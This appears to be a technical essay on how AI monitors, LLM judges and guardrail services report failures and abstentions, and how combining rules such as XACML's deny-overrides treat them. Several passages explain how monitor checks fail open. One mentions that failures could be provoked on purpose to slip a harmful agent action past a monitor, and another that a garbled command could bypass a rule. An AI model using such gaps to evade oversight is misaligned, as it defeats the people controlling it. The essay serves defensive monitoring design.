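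The choice also affects the study's main result, the share of items on which a judge makes the same decision under both wordings. Bellibatlu and colleagues count a malformed answer as a disagreement, because the judge did respond, but they exclude refused items. Sonnet's refusals left 130 of 500 pairs with no comparison. The share would be 0.486 if all 130 were disagreements and 0.746 if all were agreements. They report this whole range because the judge did not refuse items at random.

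Sonnet answered "UNCLEAR" to four of the factual questions, and five judges did so when rating coherence. The study records these answers as malformed because the prompt did not allow them. In a monitor, "unclear" would be an abstention, and a developer who counted it as a failure would miss that the monitor had evaluated the case and classified it as uncertain.

Dropping missing scores from an average can hide a judge's refusals across many reports. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score answers in Brazilian Portuguese from 1 to 10. Claude refused to score any answer to two of the six safety prompts, and the software averaged the scores for the other four. When the researchers searched their project's records, they found the same gap in all eight earlier reports.

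Menezes and colleagues' own model averaged 9.00 on the four prompts that the judge scored. Its average over all six could lie anywhere between 6.3 and 9.3, depending on how it would have scored on the missing two. The ranking of models is still a fair comparison on the four scored prompts, because the judge refused to score the same two for every model, but it contains no information about performance on those two. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items and refusals beside each average.

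In a pilot study for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), software that read verdicts from free text could not parse about 24% of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Ayyagari therefore enforced a fixed answer format in the main experiment and kept the text parser only as a fallback. The 24% figure comes from one judge and one prompt design, and Ayyagari found that judge families differ in how well they follow a requested format.

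Counting a missing answer as safe makes sense when it comes from the chatbot being tested, because an empty response gives no harmful help. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese safety questions, counts three such responses as safe refusals, and three can hardly change the result. The same rule would be wrong for the judge, because an empty response from a judge means that the item has not been assessed. A monitor's log that recorded it as "safe" would be false.

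### Forcing the answer into a fixed format

The usual remedy for unreadable answers is *constrained decoding*, which prevents the model from writing them. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, after assigning a probability to each possible next token. Constrained decoding removes the tokens that would break a prescribed format and rescales the probabilities of the rest. For example, if the format permits only "allow" and "deny", the model cannot write anything else.

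Software can also misread a monitor's answer. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses a method that takes a judge's score from its first token, which assumes that a number up to 100 is a single token. A test before the experiment showed that the judge wrote one digit at a time, so the software would have read a score of 85 as 8 and rejected every response without raising an error. In a monitor that scores suspicion, the same fault would turn a strong warning into something close to an approval.

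A monitor can still fail before or while writing its verdict, even when the output format is fixed. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* tells developers to handle refusals, length limits and content-filter interruptions separately, because each can produce output that doesn't match the format.

Rescaling causes a more serious problem when no permitted answer fits. Suppose a fault sends the monitor an empty transcript. Without a required format, it would write "There is no conversation here" with a probability of 90%, "allow" with 6% and "deny" with 4%. (These numbers are invented.) If the format permits only "allow" and "deny", their probabilities become 60% and 40%, and the most likely output is "allow". That approval would look like any other, even though "allow" had a probability of only 6% before rescaling. OpenAI warns that a model will try to follow the format even if the input has nothing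 to do with it, and may make up content as a result. *JSONSchemaBench* (2025) gives a hypothetical numerical example, in which a model starts to write 89,000 in a format that forbids commas and ends up with 890000, which is valid but ten times too large.

Forcing a model to choose a label seems to do little damage when every input has a fitting one. In *Constrained Decoding* (2026), four Qwen models labelled film reviews as positive or negative. Forcing the label left the accuracy of three models unchanged and raised the fourth from 94.6% to 94.8%. But some of the transcripts a monitor receives will be incomplete or unclear, and these may have no fitting label.

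Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested the harder situation. Three small Qwen models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, had to choose one of ten tools for a request or answer "None" if no tool was suitable. Half of the 400 requests had no suitable tool. In earlier work that Lee cites, asking for a format lowered accuracy by about 3.9 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by only about 1.6 more. That work did not cover tasks in which the format determines which answers exist.

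Lee compared three conditions with the same prompt:

- The model could write freely, up to 256 tokens.
- The model had to stop after one line.
- The model had one line and could write only a tool name or "None".

Forcing the models to choose from a list, instead of letting them write freely, clearly reduced correct "None" answers in four of the six combinations of model and language, by up to 29.5 points, even though "None" was always on the list. It didn't clearly increase them in any combination. The models also chose the right tool more often when one existed, so forcing shifted them towards naming a tool.

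For the smallest model in Korean, the one-line limit reduced correct abstention by 20.0 points, and the forced list restored 19.5 of them. Comparing only free and forced answers would therefore have shown almost no effect. Across the experiment, the list turned 698 wrong one-line responses into correct abstentions, and 545 of those responses had contained no readable answer. Lee concludes that the list repairs the output but does not improve the judgement behind it.

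Lee also measured how much probability the model had placed on forbidden tokens before the list removed them. This share did not predict how much accuracy an item lost when it was below about 48%, but above that the loss grew steeply. This suggests that a monitor's verdict deserves little trust when most of the probability lay outside the permitted answers, which operators can check if the provider exposes token probabilities. The models in this experiment are far smaller than the ones most companies would use as monitors, so the size of the effect and the threshold may not carry over.

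A monitor's format therefore needs one value for "undecided" and another for "could not evaluate". OpenAI suggests telling the model to return empty fields or a specific sentence when the input does not suit the task. The sentence is better for a monitor, because empty fields can also result from a malfunction, as they did with the judges of code comments. A named value would be clearer still. Lee's results suggest that small models may neglect the option even when it is available, so a developer should test it on broken inputs. The developer could also let the model reason first, through the provider's reasoning feature, and constrain only the format of the verdict. This would avoid the one-line limit that caused part of the damage in Lee's experiment.

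Numerical scores have the same gap. In *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a monitor reads a transcript and ends with a suspicion score from 0 to 100, where 50 means it has no idea whether the assistant did something suspicious. The scale has no value for a transcript that failed to arrive, so the monitor must choose a number anyway. The prompt also suggests treating the score as a probability, which conflicts with using 50 to mean "no idea". If one action in 1,000 is harmful, a monitor that knows nothing else about an action should put the probability of harm at 0.1%, not 50%.

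An output format that allows only "safe" or "unsafe" can hide a monitor's doubt. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that adding harmless Wikipedia documents to the input pushed guard models' verdicts towards "safe", which reduced false alarms but also masked unsafe requests. The paper gives two possible explanations. The extra text may make the models uncertain, and they default to "safe" when uncertain, or they may associate encyclopedia text with safe content. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. A developer could see whether doubt was the cause only if the format included an "undecided" option.

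An extra option helps only with problems the monitor can detect. The monitor can report an empty transcript, but not an outage on its own server or a sentence that other software removed before it received the conversation.

### When harmful actions fail more often

The refusals in these studies were concentrated on particular inputs. Sonnet refused about a quarter of the calls about medical passages and none on the other three tasks. The judge in Menezes and colleagues' evaluation refused the same two safety prompts every time. This pattern matters because if failures were random, a failed check would give no information about the action, and the monitor would lose detections only in proportion to its failure rate. Neither study measured whether harmful agent actions make a monitor fail more often than harmless ones, so the inputs to the following calculation are illustrative.

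Suppose an agent proposes a million actions, of which 0.1% are harmful. The monitor's evaluation fails on 1% of the harmless actions and 20% of the harmful ones. The monitor catches 95% of the harmful actions it does evaluate.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed actions | 999,000 | 1,000 |
| Evaluation fails | 9,990 | 200 |
| Evaluation completes | 989,010 | 800 |
| Monitor objects | not needed here | 760 |

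Of the 10,190 failures, 200 involve a harmful action, so the probability of harm given a failure is about 2%, roughly twenty times the base rate. In general, a failure multiplies the odds of harm by the failure rate for harmful actions divided by the failure rate for harmless ones, which is 20 here. With the shop's costs from the previous section, an action with a 0.1% chance of harm should run, while one with a 2% chance should go to a person.

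If the enforcement point fails open, the monitor stops 760 of the 1,000 harmful actions. Its overall detection is 76%, although it catches 95% of what it evaluates:

overall detection = (1 − failure rate on harmful actions) × detection when evaluated = 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76.

Reducing evaluation failures would improve detection more than using a better model. With a 20% failure rate on harmful actions, even a monitor that caught every harmful action it evaluated would detect only 80% of them. Halving the failure rate to 10% would raise overall detection to 85.5% with the same model.

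The overall failure rate does not show any of this. It is 1.02% in the example, which most operators would probably find acceptable. If the same number of failures were spread evenly over all actions, overall detection would be about 94%. To tell the two situations apart, a developer has to run known harmful actions through the monitor and record every missing answer.

How the developer scores that test matters as much as it did for the judges. Suppose the monitor flags 760 of 1,000 planted harmful actions, lets 40 through and returns no result for 200. If the enforcement point fails open, the 200 count as missed and the detection rate is 76%. If it fails closed, they count as stopped and the rate is 96%, though the system would also have blocked the 9,990 harmless actions whose checks failed. Software that averages over completed evaluations drops the 200 and reports 95%, which is incorrect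 for both systems.

The ratio of 20 would also differ between causes of failure. Rate limits apply regardless of what a command does, so reaching one is probably weak evidence of harm, although an agent stuck in a loop of deletions would reach the limit sooner than one working normally. A refusal in the cyber-harm category depends directly on the content, but in a company whose staff do legitimate security work, most such refusals may still involve harmless actions. A developer who records the cause of each failure can estimate these probabilities separately. But estimates from ordinary traffic will be too low if someone deliberately provokes failures to get a harmful action past the monitor.

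## How result formats record abstention and failure

A developer can estimate how often harmful actions make a check fail only if the check's result format distinguishes failures from other results. Some formats have a value for each of the five outcomes, while others record failures in a separate field that a program can easily miss. The *main field* is the one that calling code is most likely to read, such as a yes-or-no answer or an overall status. A format is safest when a program that reads only the main field still won't treat a crash as a clean result.

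### Exit codes

When a program ends, it hands a number called an *exit code* to the program that started it. By Unix convention, 0 means success and any other number means failure. Claude Code runs a command hook as a separate program and reads its exit code together with whatever it printed. For hooks that run before a tool call, Anthropic defines these results:

| How the hook ends | What Claude Code concludes | What happens to the call |
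|---|---|---|
| Code 0, no output | No decision | Continues to the ordinary permission rules |
| Code 0, decision in JSON | Allow, deny, ask or defer | Depends on the decision |
| Code 2 | Denial | Stops |
| Any other code, no decision printed | Non-blocking error | Continues, with an error notice |
| Still running at the time limit | No decision | Continues to the ordinary permission rules |

The `onFailure` setting can make the failures in the last two rows stop the call instead.

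The protocol can represent all five outcomes. "Ask" sends the call to the user, which suits an inconclusive check. "Defer" pauses the run so that another program can collect an answer, so it is not an abstention, despite its name. The protocol's weakness is its handling of timeouts. Claude Code discards the output of a hook that exceeds its time limit and treats the hook as having made no decision, the same as a hook that examined the command and had nothing to report.

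Many script authors are surprised that Claude Code shows an error notice and lets the call continue when a hook ends with `exit 1`. Because 1 is the usual code for failure, they may use it to refuse a command. Anthropic warns about this and tells developers to use 2 in policy hooks. The Prompt Shelf, a third-party guide, says that any non-zero code from a hook on the Stop event, which runs when Claude is about to finish, makes Claude carry on, but Anthropic reserves that effect for 2. On a Windows computer without the Git Bash shell, a failing hook can block the call, so a developer who tests `exit 1` there may conclude that it works as a denial everywhere.

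Reading 1 as a denial would confuse refusals with crashes, because a Python script that crashes on an unhandled exception also exits with 1. Claude Code uses 2 for denials instead, but Bash, which runs many hook scripts, also exits with 2 when it meets a syntax error. *Hook Exit Codes* gives the example of a script that is missing the word `then` after an `if`. Bash aborts with a 2, and Claude Code blocks the tool call. If the hook applies to every tool, the agent can't read or edit files either, so it can't repair the script. The guide recommends checking a script's syntax with `bash -n` before installing it, and limiting a new hook to one tool.

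In this case an evaluation failure looks like a deny verdict. The script's error output becomes the reason for the denial, so a person who reads "syntax error" there can tell what happened, but in a log that keeps only the exit code, the failure looks like an ordinary refusal. Claude Code handles this better on a few other events, including Stop. If a hook for one of these events exits with code 2, prints no result, and reports a missing file in its error output, Claude Code treats the run as a non-blocking error. It has to infer the failure from the wording of the error message because the exit code is ambiguous.

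It is more dangerous when a denial turns into code 0, since Claude Code then sees an abstention and shows no error. Anthropic's documentation describes two ways in which this can happen:

- A Bash script normally ends with the code of its last command. If it runs a policy check that ends with 2 and then uploads some usage statistics successfully, the script as a whole ends with 0. Anthropic's sample script adds `|| exit $?` after the check, which makes the script stop there and pass on the check's code.
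- A hook prints a correct denial in JSON, but the user's shell profile prints a greeting first. Claude Code reads the whole output as plain text and finds no decision in it. Even `onFailure` does not help, because Claude Code does not count plain text from a command hook as a failure.

Hooks can also be web services, and their status codes are similarly easy to misread. A web server normally refuses a request with a status such as 403, "forbidden", but Claude Code treats any status outside the 200s as a failed hook, so by default the tool call continues. To deny the call, the service has to return a success status such as 200 and put the denial in the body of its response. A success status with an empty body means no decision.

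### A boolean with a side flag

OpenAI's Guardrails library has a much smaller vocabulary. OpenAI's *Types* defines the record that each check returns. The record's main field, `tripwire_triggered`, is true if the check found a critical problem. `execution_failed` is true if the check did not run properly, and `original_exception` holds the error that stopped it. The `info` dictionary holds any other details and must include the text that the check processed.

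A caller who reads only `tripwire_triggered` sees "false" when a check approves, when it does not apply and, by default, when it crashes. An undecided check must also return true or false, depending on the threshold its author set. The side flag identifies failures, but the record does not distinguish either kind of abstention (not applicable or undecided) from an approval unless the author adds a custom entry to `info`.

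When a guardrail cannot run, for instance because its configuration names a model that does not exist, OpenAI's library by default returns `tripwire_triggered=False` and continues, according to the *Quickstart*. Continuing is a policy choice that some applications may prefer. Recording "false" in the main field is a separate choice about format, and it misleads any later reader who does not know about the `execution_failed` flag. The sample program in the *Quickstart* handles only the exception for a triggered tripwire and never checks `execution_failed`, so a developer who copies it would not learn that the guardrail had stopped working.

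The record's default values can also hide a failure. The author of a check must set `tripwire_triggered`, but `execution_failed` defaults to false. If the author catches a network error and returns a record with only the required fields set, the record marks the check as having run properly. OpenAI's code rejects a record that reports a failure without an exception, but it accepts one that contains an exception while `execution_failed` is still false.

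OpenAI also offers a strict mode, `raise_guardrail_errors=True`, in which a guardrail error raises an exception instead of returning a record, so the caller has no `tripwire_triggered` value to misread. If the calling code does not handle the exception, the program normally stops, which is inconvenient but makes the failure hard to overlook.

### An error object beside the ratings

Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, runs a content filter on the prompts and answers of the models it hosts. The main field for a caller is `finish_reason`. According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, it contains "content_filter" if the filter removed some or all of the answer, and "stop" or "length" if the answer ended in the usual way. When the filter blocks a prompt, the caller receives an HTTP 400 error.

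Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes a separate object that records a severity, from "safe" to "high", for each of four kinds of harm, and whether the service filtered the text. This distinguishes what the filter found from what the service did, so the record can show that an answer had a severity of "low" and still reached the user.

If the filter is down or too slow, the service returns the answer unfiltered. The HTTP status is 200 and `finish_reason` is "stop" or "length", so a caller who checks only these can't tell that the answer wasn't filtered. The only sign is an error object in place of the ratings, with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered". Microsoft advises developers to check that this object is absent.

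In *Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error*, henry_coding101 (2025) posted a response that shows how hard the trace is to interpret. The developer had written a blocklist for a Cantonese term related to self-harm that the standard filter did not recognise. The blocklist blocked prompts containing the term but not answers. The posted response had a `finish_reason` of "stop" and contained the error object, so the filter had not run on the answer. One reply still advised checking the blocklist's pattern, even though it was evidently working on prompts.

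This mistake is easy to make because "not filtered" in the message can mean either that the filter removed nothing or that it never ran. In *GPT-4 content_filter_error*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a script that used tool calls received a `finish_reason` of "stop", the same error object and no content, although the model had generated 1,192 tokens. Someone replied that the message seemed to suggest there was no filtering.

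In both of these responses, the error object was in a field called `content_filter_result`, while a separate field, `content_filter_results`, was empty. Microsoft's developer page used to tell developers to check the singular field for the error, and the current version names the plural one. The service may have changed along with the page. But a program that followed the current advice would find no error in a response like these and would treat the filter as having run.

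It would be safer to check for a rating in every category the developer expects, as evidence that the filter ran, but this also depends on the version of the service. Microsoft's overview includes a case in which every answer passes the filter and the response contains no moderation details. According to the page on annotations, however, the service returns ratings in all cases from certain versions onwards. An empty object therefore means that the content passed in one version, but probably that the filter did not run in another.

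Azure can also apply such filters to an agent's tool calls, a feature still in preview. Microsoft notes that some of its controls do not yet support agents. Adding one of them to an agent's guardrail has no effect on that agent. A control that never starts produces no result, so a caller can notice the gap only by comparing the results with a list of the controls that should have run.

### Separate fields for execution and match

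Google Cloud's Model Armor runs text through filters for risks such as prompt injection, malicious links and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *SanitizationResult* defines a result with one overall field for what the filters found and another for whether they ran. `filterMatchState` is either MATCH_FOUND or NO_MATCH_FOUND. Regardless of the match state, `invocationResult` is SUCCESS if every filter ran, PARTIAL if only some ran, and FAILURE if none ran. Each filter also has its own `matchState` and `executionState`, and can attach a message explaining why it was skipped.

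Suppose the shop adds Model Armor as a fourth check and sends it the text of each tool call. Four filters run and find nothing, but the filter for prompt injection hits a server error. By Google's definitions, the result would be:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| `filterMatchState` | NO_MATCH_FOUND |
| `invocationResult` | PARTIAL |
| `executionState` of the injection filter | EXECUTION_SKIPPED |
| `executionState` of the other four | EXECUTION_SUCCESS |

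The record is accurate and complete, but a caller who reads only `filterMatchState` would conclude that the text is clean. Google's reference describes NO_MATCH_FOUND as meaning that the input "passed all filters", which is not true here. TrueFoundry, which connects Model Armor to its own gateway, documents a rule that blocks content if `filterMatchState` is MATCH_FOUND or any filter reports a match. A gateway that applied only that rule would let this text through without an injection check.

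One advantage of keeping the two fields independent is that a result can contain both MATCH_FOUND and PARTIAL, as when the filter for malicious links finds a match while the injection filter is down. A single field would have to drop one of these facts. The match is enough reason to block the text, and the operator still learns that a filter needs attention.

Google Cloud uses 0 for "unspecified" in both the execution field and the match field. In the execution field, 1 means success and 2 means skipped. Software often sends such fields as numbers, and in Google's data format a receiver reads a missing number as 0. If a fault strips these fields from a result, the receiver therefore reads them as "unspecified" rather than as "the filter ran" or "no match". In OpenAI's record, by contrast, a missing `execution_failed` means that execution did not fail.

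Two other fields can show that a filter checked only part of its input. The sensitive-data filter can set `findingsTruncated` to true when there may be more findings than it returned, for example because the text was too large. The virus scanner reports how many bytes it scanned, which the caller can compare with the number it sent. A monitor could similarly report how much of a transcript it read.

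Model Armor has no value for "not applicable" or "undecided", although some filters report a confidence level. Its EXECUTION_SKIPPED value covers server errors, which may disappear within seconds, and permission problems, which last until somebody changes the settings. A program has to interpret the error code or the attached message to tell which occurred.

### Seven results for an email

Email has had a more expressive format for over a decade. A domain's owner can publish a list of the servers allowed to send mail in the domain's name. A receiving server looks up this list through the DNS, the internet's directory of names, and checks whether the server delivering the message is on it. *Sender Policy Framework (SPF)* (Kitterman, 2014), the standard also known as RFC 7208, defines seven results for this check.

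| Result | When the check returns it | Nearest outcome for an agent's check |
|---|---|---|
| pass | The list authorises the server | Allow |
| fail | The list excludes the server | Deny |
| softfail | The owner believes the server is probably not authorised | Undecided, leaning towards deny |
| neutral | The owner makes no statement about the server | Undecided |
| none | There is no list, or no usable domain name to look up | Not applicable |
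| temperror | A passing fault, usually in the DNS, stopped the check | Evaluation failure; a retry may work |
| permerror | The published list is faulty | Evaluation failure; somebody must correct the list |

All seven are values of the main field, so a caller who reads only that field still sees the failure and what kind it was. A lookup that times out produces "temperror", and a receiver that rejects the message for this reason should use a reply code for temporary failures, so that the sender tries again later. A syntax error in the list, or a list that requires more than ten further lookups, produces "permerror", and retrying won't help until the domain's owner corrects the list.

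Kitterman requires receivers to treat "neutral" exactly like "none" because domain owners often publish a cautious list first to test it. They would have less reason to do so if their mail then fared worse than mail from domains with no list. This reasoning does not apply to an undecided monitor, whose result is a mild warning about the action. Either way, the record should keep the different kinds of abstention separate, because whoever sets the policy may later want to treat them differently.

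Even here, abstention and failure are not perfectly separated. "None" covers a domain that publishes no list, which is a clear case of "not applicable", but it also covers a malformed domain name, which is closer to missing input. Because the sender chooses the name, a forger could avoid a "fail" by supplying one the check can't look up. Kitterman notes that many mail servers have long rejected mail from invalid or non-existent domains, which prevents this. Similarly, an agent's command could be garbled so that a rule can't parse it. If the rule reports "not applicable" for such a command, the agent or an attacker can bypass it.

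A receiver can also respond badly to an accurate label. Kitterman warns that a malicious domain could publish a list designed to exhaust the receiver's resources. If the receiver accepts mail after a "temperror", a message that should have failed the check may get through.

The standard recommends that the receiving server record the result in the message's header, with enough information for someone to repeat the check later. This includes the sending server's address and, after an error, a description of the problem. The header can also name the list entry that matched, or contain the word "default" if none did. An administrator can then see whether a "neutral" result came from an explicit entry or from the lack of a matching one, which may be an oversight.

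### What a safer format needs

The next table compares what each format puts in its main field when a check fails and when it does not apply.

| Format | Main field | Failed check | Check that does not apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code command hook | Exit code | Usually 1 or another error code; 2 for a Bash syntax error | 0 |
| OpenAI Guardrails, default mode | `tripwire_triggered` | False | False |
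| Azure content filter | `finish_reason` | "stop" or "length" | "stop" or "length" |
| Model Armor, no other filter matching | `filterMatchState` | NO_MATCH_FOUND | NO_MATCH_FOUND |
| SPF | Result | "temperror" or "permerror" | "none" |

OpenAI, Microsoft and Google all provide a way to detect a failure, but the caller has to know where to look. A result format therefore needs more than a field for the execution status. It should also stop callers from using the verdict without checking the status.

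The standard programming tool for this is the *tagged union*, a data type that takes one of several named forms, each with its own fields. A result could take the form "completed", which contains a finding, or "failed", which contains a cause and no finding. In a language such as Rust, a program won't compile if it reads the finding without first checking which form the result has. An exception, as in OpenAI's strict mode, achieves something similar while the program runs, but an unhandled exception may end the whole session when stopping a single action would have been enough.

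JSON, the text format that most of these products use to exchange results, offers no such protection. The sender can leave out the finding after a failure, but the effect of the missing field depends on the receiver's code. In JavaScript, reading a missing field gives the value `undefined`. The test `finding !== "deny"` is then true, so a program that runs any action not denied will run this one. The test `finding === "allow"` is false, so the result does not permit the action. Enforcement code should therefore check for a finding that permits the action rather than for the absence of a denial.

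A field's default value should mean "unknown" or "failed", never "allow". The simplest way to guarantee this is to create the record before calling the check, with the status set to "failed", and to overwrite that status only when a readable result arrives. If the check or the program that called it crashes, the record is already correct.

A group of checks also needs a record of which ones should have run. Model Armor's PARTIAL shows that a filter is missing from the overall result. The list of expected checks has to come from outside the checks, because a control that never takes effect, such as an unsupported control in Azure, can't report its own absence. Each check's record should also show how much of the intended input the check received.

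Finally, the record of a failure should show whether a retry could help. For the shop's monitor, a timeout or a rate limit may clear by itself, but a misspelled model name will not. A refusal by the provider's filter may recur every time for the same transcript, as it did with the judge in Menezes and colleagues' evaluation, so repeating the request unchanged would probably waste time.

Each new value these rules add is one more case for the enforcement code to handle, and a developer under pressure may treat all the unfamiliar ones as "allow". A boolean is easier to use and may be good enough for a check whose failure does not matter. It is riskier for a check that is supposed to stop the deletion of a production database, because the check can still abstain or fail even if the format has no values for those outcomes.

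### A sample record

The following record applies these rules to the shop's three checks. It combines features of the formats above and is not a standard, so the names of the fields are arbitrary. This is how it looks after the monitor has timed out:

```json
{
  "action": "call-318",
  "check": "transcript-monitor",
  "check_version": "2026-11-03",
  "execution": "failed",
  "failure": {
    "cause": "timeout",
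    "retry": "may_help",
    "detail": "no reply within 10 seconds"
  },
  "input": {
    "user_messages_expected": 12,
    "user_messages_sent": 12
  }
}
```

The record has no `finding` field because the monitor did not reach a finding. If the evaluation had completed, the record would contain `finding` and `reason` but not `failure`. The table shows all five outcomes for the proposal to delete `orders_old`. A dash means the record does not have that field, not that the field is empty.

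| Outcome | `check` | `execution` | `finding` | `reason` | `failure` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Permission policy | completed | allow | Agent may delete tables in this database | – |
| Deny | Permission policy | completed | deny | Agent has read access only | – |
| Not applicable | Path rule | completed | not_applicable | Command names no file | – |
| Undecided | Monitor | completed | undecided | Unclear whether "old tables" includes `orders_old` | – |
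| Evaluation failure | Monitor | failed | – | – | Timeout; retry may help |

The enforcement point, rather than the check, writes the `execution` field because a check that crashes can't record its own failure. The enforcement point starts with the list of checks the action requires and creates a record with the status "failed" for each one. When a check returns an answer, the enforcement point examines it before changing the status. If the monitor returns broken JSON, an empty string or a value that is not one of the four findings, the status stays "failed" and the cause becomes "unreadable". If an administrator has switched a check off, the list marks it as disabled and the enforcement point creates no record for it.

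The `input` field covers the case where the monitor lost part of its transcript. The shop's monitor relies on the developer's messages, so the software that assembles the transcript counts them. If that software condensed the conversation and sent only 7 of the developer's 12 messages in full, the enforcement point records a failure with the cause "missing_input", even if the monitor answered "allow". This rule is strict, because the other five messages may have been irrelevant. A shop that found it too disruptive could send the developer's messages in full and condense only the rest.

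The `reason` field lets an operator distinguish cases with the same finding, such as "undecided" because of novelty and "undecided" because of ambiguity. The path rule could record the pattern it compared, as an SPF header records the entry that matched. If the log showed that the rule had compared every command with `db/prodution`, someone might notice the misspelling.

If every check that should have run has one record, an operator can calculate the monitor's failure rate from the `execution` fields and its coverage from the `finding` fields of the completed records. A timeout then raises the failure rate but does not change the coverage.

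## Combining results from several checks

The shop's enforcement point now has one record for each of its three checks, but it must make a single decision about deleting `orders_old`. Suppose the permission policy returned "allow", the path rule did not apply, and the monitor timed out. The *combining rule*, which turns the results of several checks into one decision, determines whether the table is deleted. Even when every record is accurate, a combining rule can treat abstention and failure as the same result.

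### Four decisions

OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML)*, a standard language for writing policies about who may do what in a computer system, addresses this problem in detail. Version 4.0 is a draft from September 2024. An XACML *rule* has a condition and an effect, which is either Permit or Deny. A *policy* groups rules or smaller policies and specifies the combining rule that applies to them.

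An XACML rule or policy evaluates to Permit, Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate. The first three correspond to "allow", "deny" and "not applicable", and Indeterminate means that an error prevented a result. *A Formal Language for Specifying Policy Combining Algorithms in Access Control* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2008) gives examples of such errors: a database that does not answer, a condition that divides by zero, and a request that lacks a fact the policy needs, such as the requester's income. XACML has no decision for "undecided", because a condition that evaluates without an error is either true or false.

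A rule has only one effect, so even a failed rule leaves some possibilities open and excludes others. If its effect is Permit, it could have returned Permit or NotApplicable, but never Deny. XACML records this in three extended values:

| Value | What the failed rule or policy could have returned | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Indeterminate{P} | Permit, but not Deny | A rule that grants table deletion to certain users |
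| Indeterminate{D} | Deny, but not Permit | The path rule |
| Indeterminate{DP} | Either | A monitor that can answer "allow" or "deny" |

### Deny-overrides, step by step

*Deny-overrides* is XACML's combining rule for cases where a denial should take priority. OASIS describes it in seven steps, and the first one that fits gives the result:

1. If any result is Deny, the combined result is Deny.
2. If any is Indeterminate{DP}, the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}.
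3. If any is Indeterminate{D} and another is Indeterminate{P} or Permit, the combined result is Indeterminate{DP}.
4. If any is Indeterminate{D}, the combined result is Indeterminate{D}.
5. If any is Permit, the combined result is Permit.
6. If any is Indeterminate{P}, the combined result is Indeterminate{P}.
7. Otherwise, the combined result is NotApplicable.

Suppose the shop's permission policy contains two Permit rules. One lets the cleanup agent delete tables, and the other lets anyone on the on-call rota do so. The first returns Permit. The second cannot be evaluated because the server that holds the rota is down, so it returns Indeterminate{P}. Steps 1 to 4 do not apply, and step 5 gives Permit. This is correct because, if the server had been working, the second rule could only have returned Permit or NotApplicable, and the deletion would have gone ahead either way.

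The rota rule could instead be a Deny rule that blocks all deletions during a sales freeze. If the server for the calendar that lists the freeze dates is down, the rule's value is Indeterminate{D}. There is also a Permit, so step 3 gives Indeterminate{DP}. With a working calendar, the result would have been Deny during a freeze and Permit at any other time. Without it, the policy engine cannot determine which is correct. The engine removes the letters in braces before it replies, so the enforcement point receives only Indeterminate.

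In both cases, replacing the failed result with each value it could have had and combining the results again shows whether the failure matters. If the outcome is always the same, the failure made no difference. The seven steps give the same answer without trying every possibility.

A Deny determines the combined result even if other checks have failed, so the code in the standard stops evaluating rules at the first Deny. This saves time, but records like the shop's start with the status "failed", so an enforcement point that stops early has to mark the remaining checks as skipped. Otherwise its failure rate will include checks it never needed to call.

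### Why the standard distinguishes failed results

In XACML 2.0, the deny-overrides rule turned an Indeterminate (an error result) from any policy into a Deny. In October 2008, Erik Rissanen of the software company Axiomatics told OASIS's XACML committee that this was incorrect and insecure, even though it appears to fail closed. The enforcement point received a Deny with no sign of the error, so faults in policies could go unnoticed. An attacker might also cause a harmful decision by interrupting the services that supply facts about users.

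Rissanen found a similar fault in *permit-overrides*, where a Permit takes priority over a Deny. The algorithm combined one Deny and one Indeterminate into a definite Deny, although the failed policy might have returned a Permit, which would have overridden the Deny. Where availability is critical, an operator may want access to continue after an error, but the enforcement point can't apply that preference if the error is labelled "Deny".

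Rissanen proposed that an Indeterminate should stay Indeterminate unless some policy returned a Deny. Rich Levinson of Oracle first suggested counting a failed Deny rule as a Deny, so that nobody could reverse a decision by withholding facts. Levinson then argued for recording which effect the failed part could have had. Rissanen replied that Olav Bandmann had suggested much the same a couple of years earlier, but that they had not posted it because they expected the committee to find it too controversial.

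The example that Levinson gave the next month, archived as OASIS's *Combining algorithms*, shows what the extra information is for. There are three rules. One Permit rule returns Permit, a second Permit rule fails, and a Deny rule does not apply. In a single deny-overrides policy, they give Permit. Now an administrator moves the second and third rules into a policy of their own, perhaps because another team maintains them, and combines the two policies with deny-overrides. Nothing about the request has changed, but the result depends on how the outer policy treats errors:

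| Treatment of the failed inner policy | Combined result |
|---|---|
| XACML 2.0: the error counts as Deny | Deny |
| Rissanen's proposal: the error stays Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Extended values: the error is Indeterminate{P} | Permit |

Li and colleagues used the same arrangement in their paper that year and argued that the result should be Permit, because the only rule that could deny the request did not apply to it. Rissanen conceded that the extended version was more consistent, but was much more confident that the short, four-step rule was correct. He thought the extension added complexity for fairly little value.

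The committee's current draft uses the extended values, but Rissanen's worry still applies to anyone who copies the idea for an agent, because the developer must state in advance which verdicts each check can give. If someone later adds a denial to a check labelled permit-only, the combining rule will ignore failures that matter. The draft's sensible default for this is to treat an Indeterminate as Indeterminate{DP} if it comes from a component that does not track the extended values.

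### Rules that always return a verdict

Some applications have no use for NotApplicable or Indeterminate. XACML offers them two simpler rules, which OASIS recommends particularly for the top level of a set of policies:

- *Deny-unless-permit* returns Permit if any result is Permit, and Deny otherwise.
- *Permit-unless-deny* returns Deny if any result is Deny, and Permit otherwise.

Both rules collapse "not applicable" and "failed". The next table compares them with deny-overrides.

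| Results to combine | Deny-overrides | Deny-unless-permit | Permit-unless-deny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit, and one not applicable | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit, and one failed that could only have permitted | Permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit, and one failed that could have denied | Indeterminate | Permit | Permit |
| Permit and Deny | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| All not applicable | NotApplicable | Deny | Permit |
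| All failed | Indeterminate | Deny | Permit |

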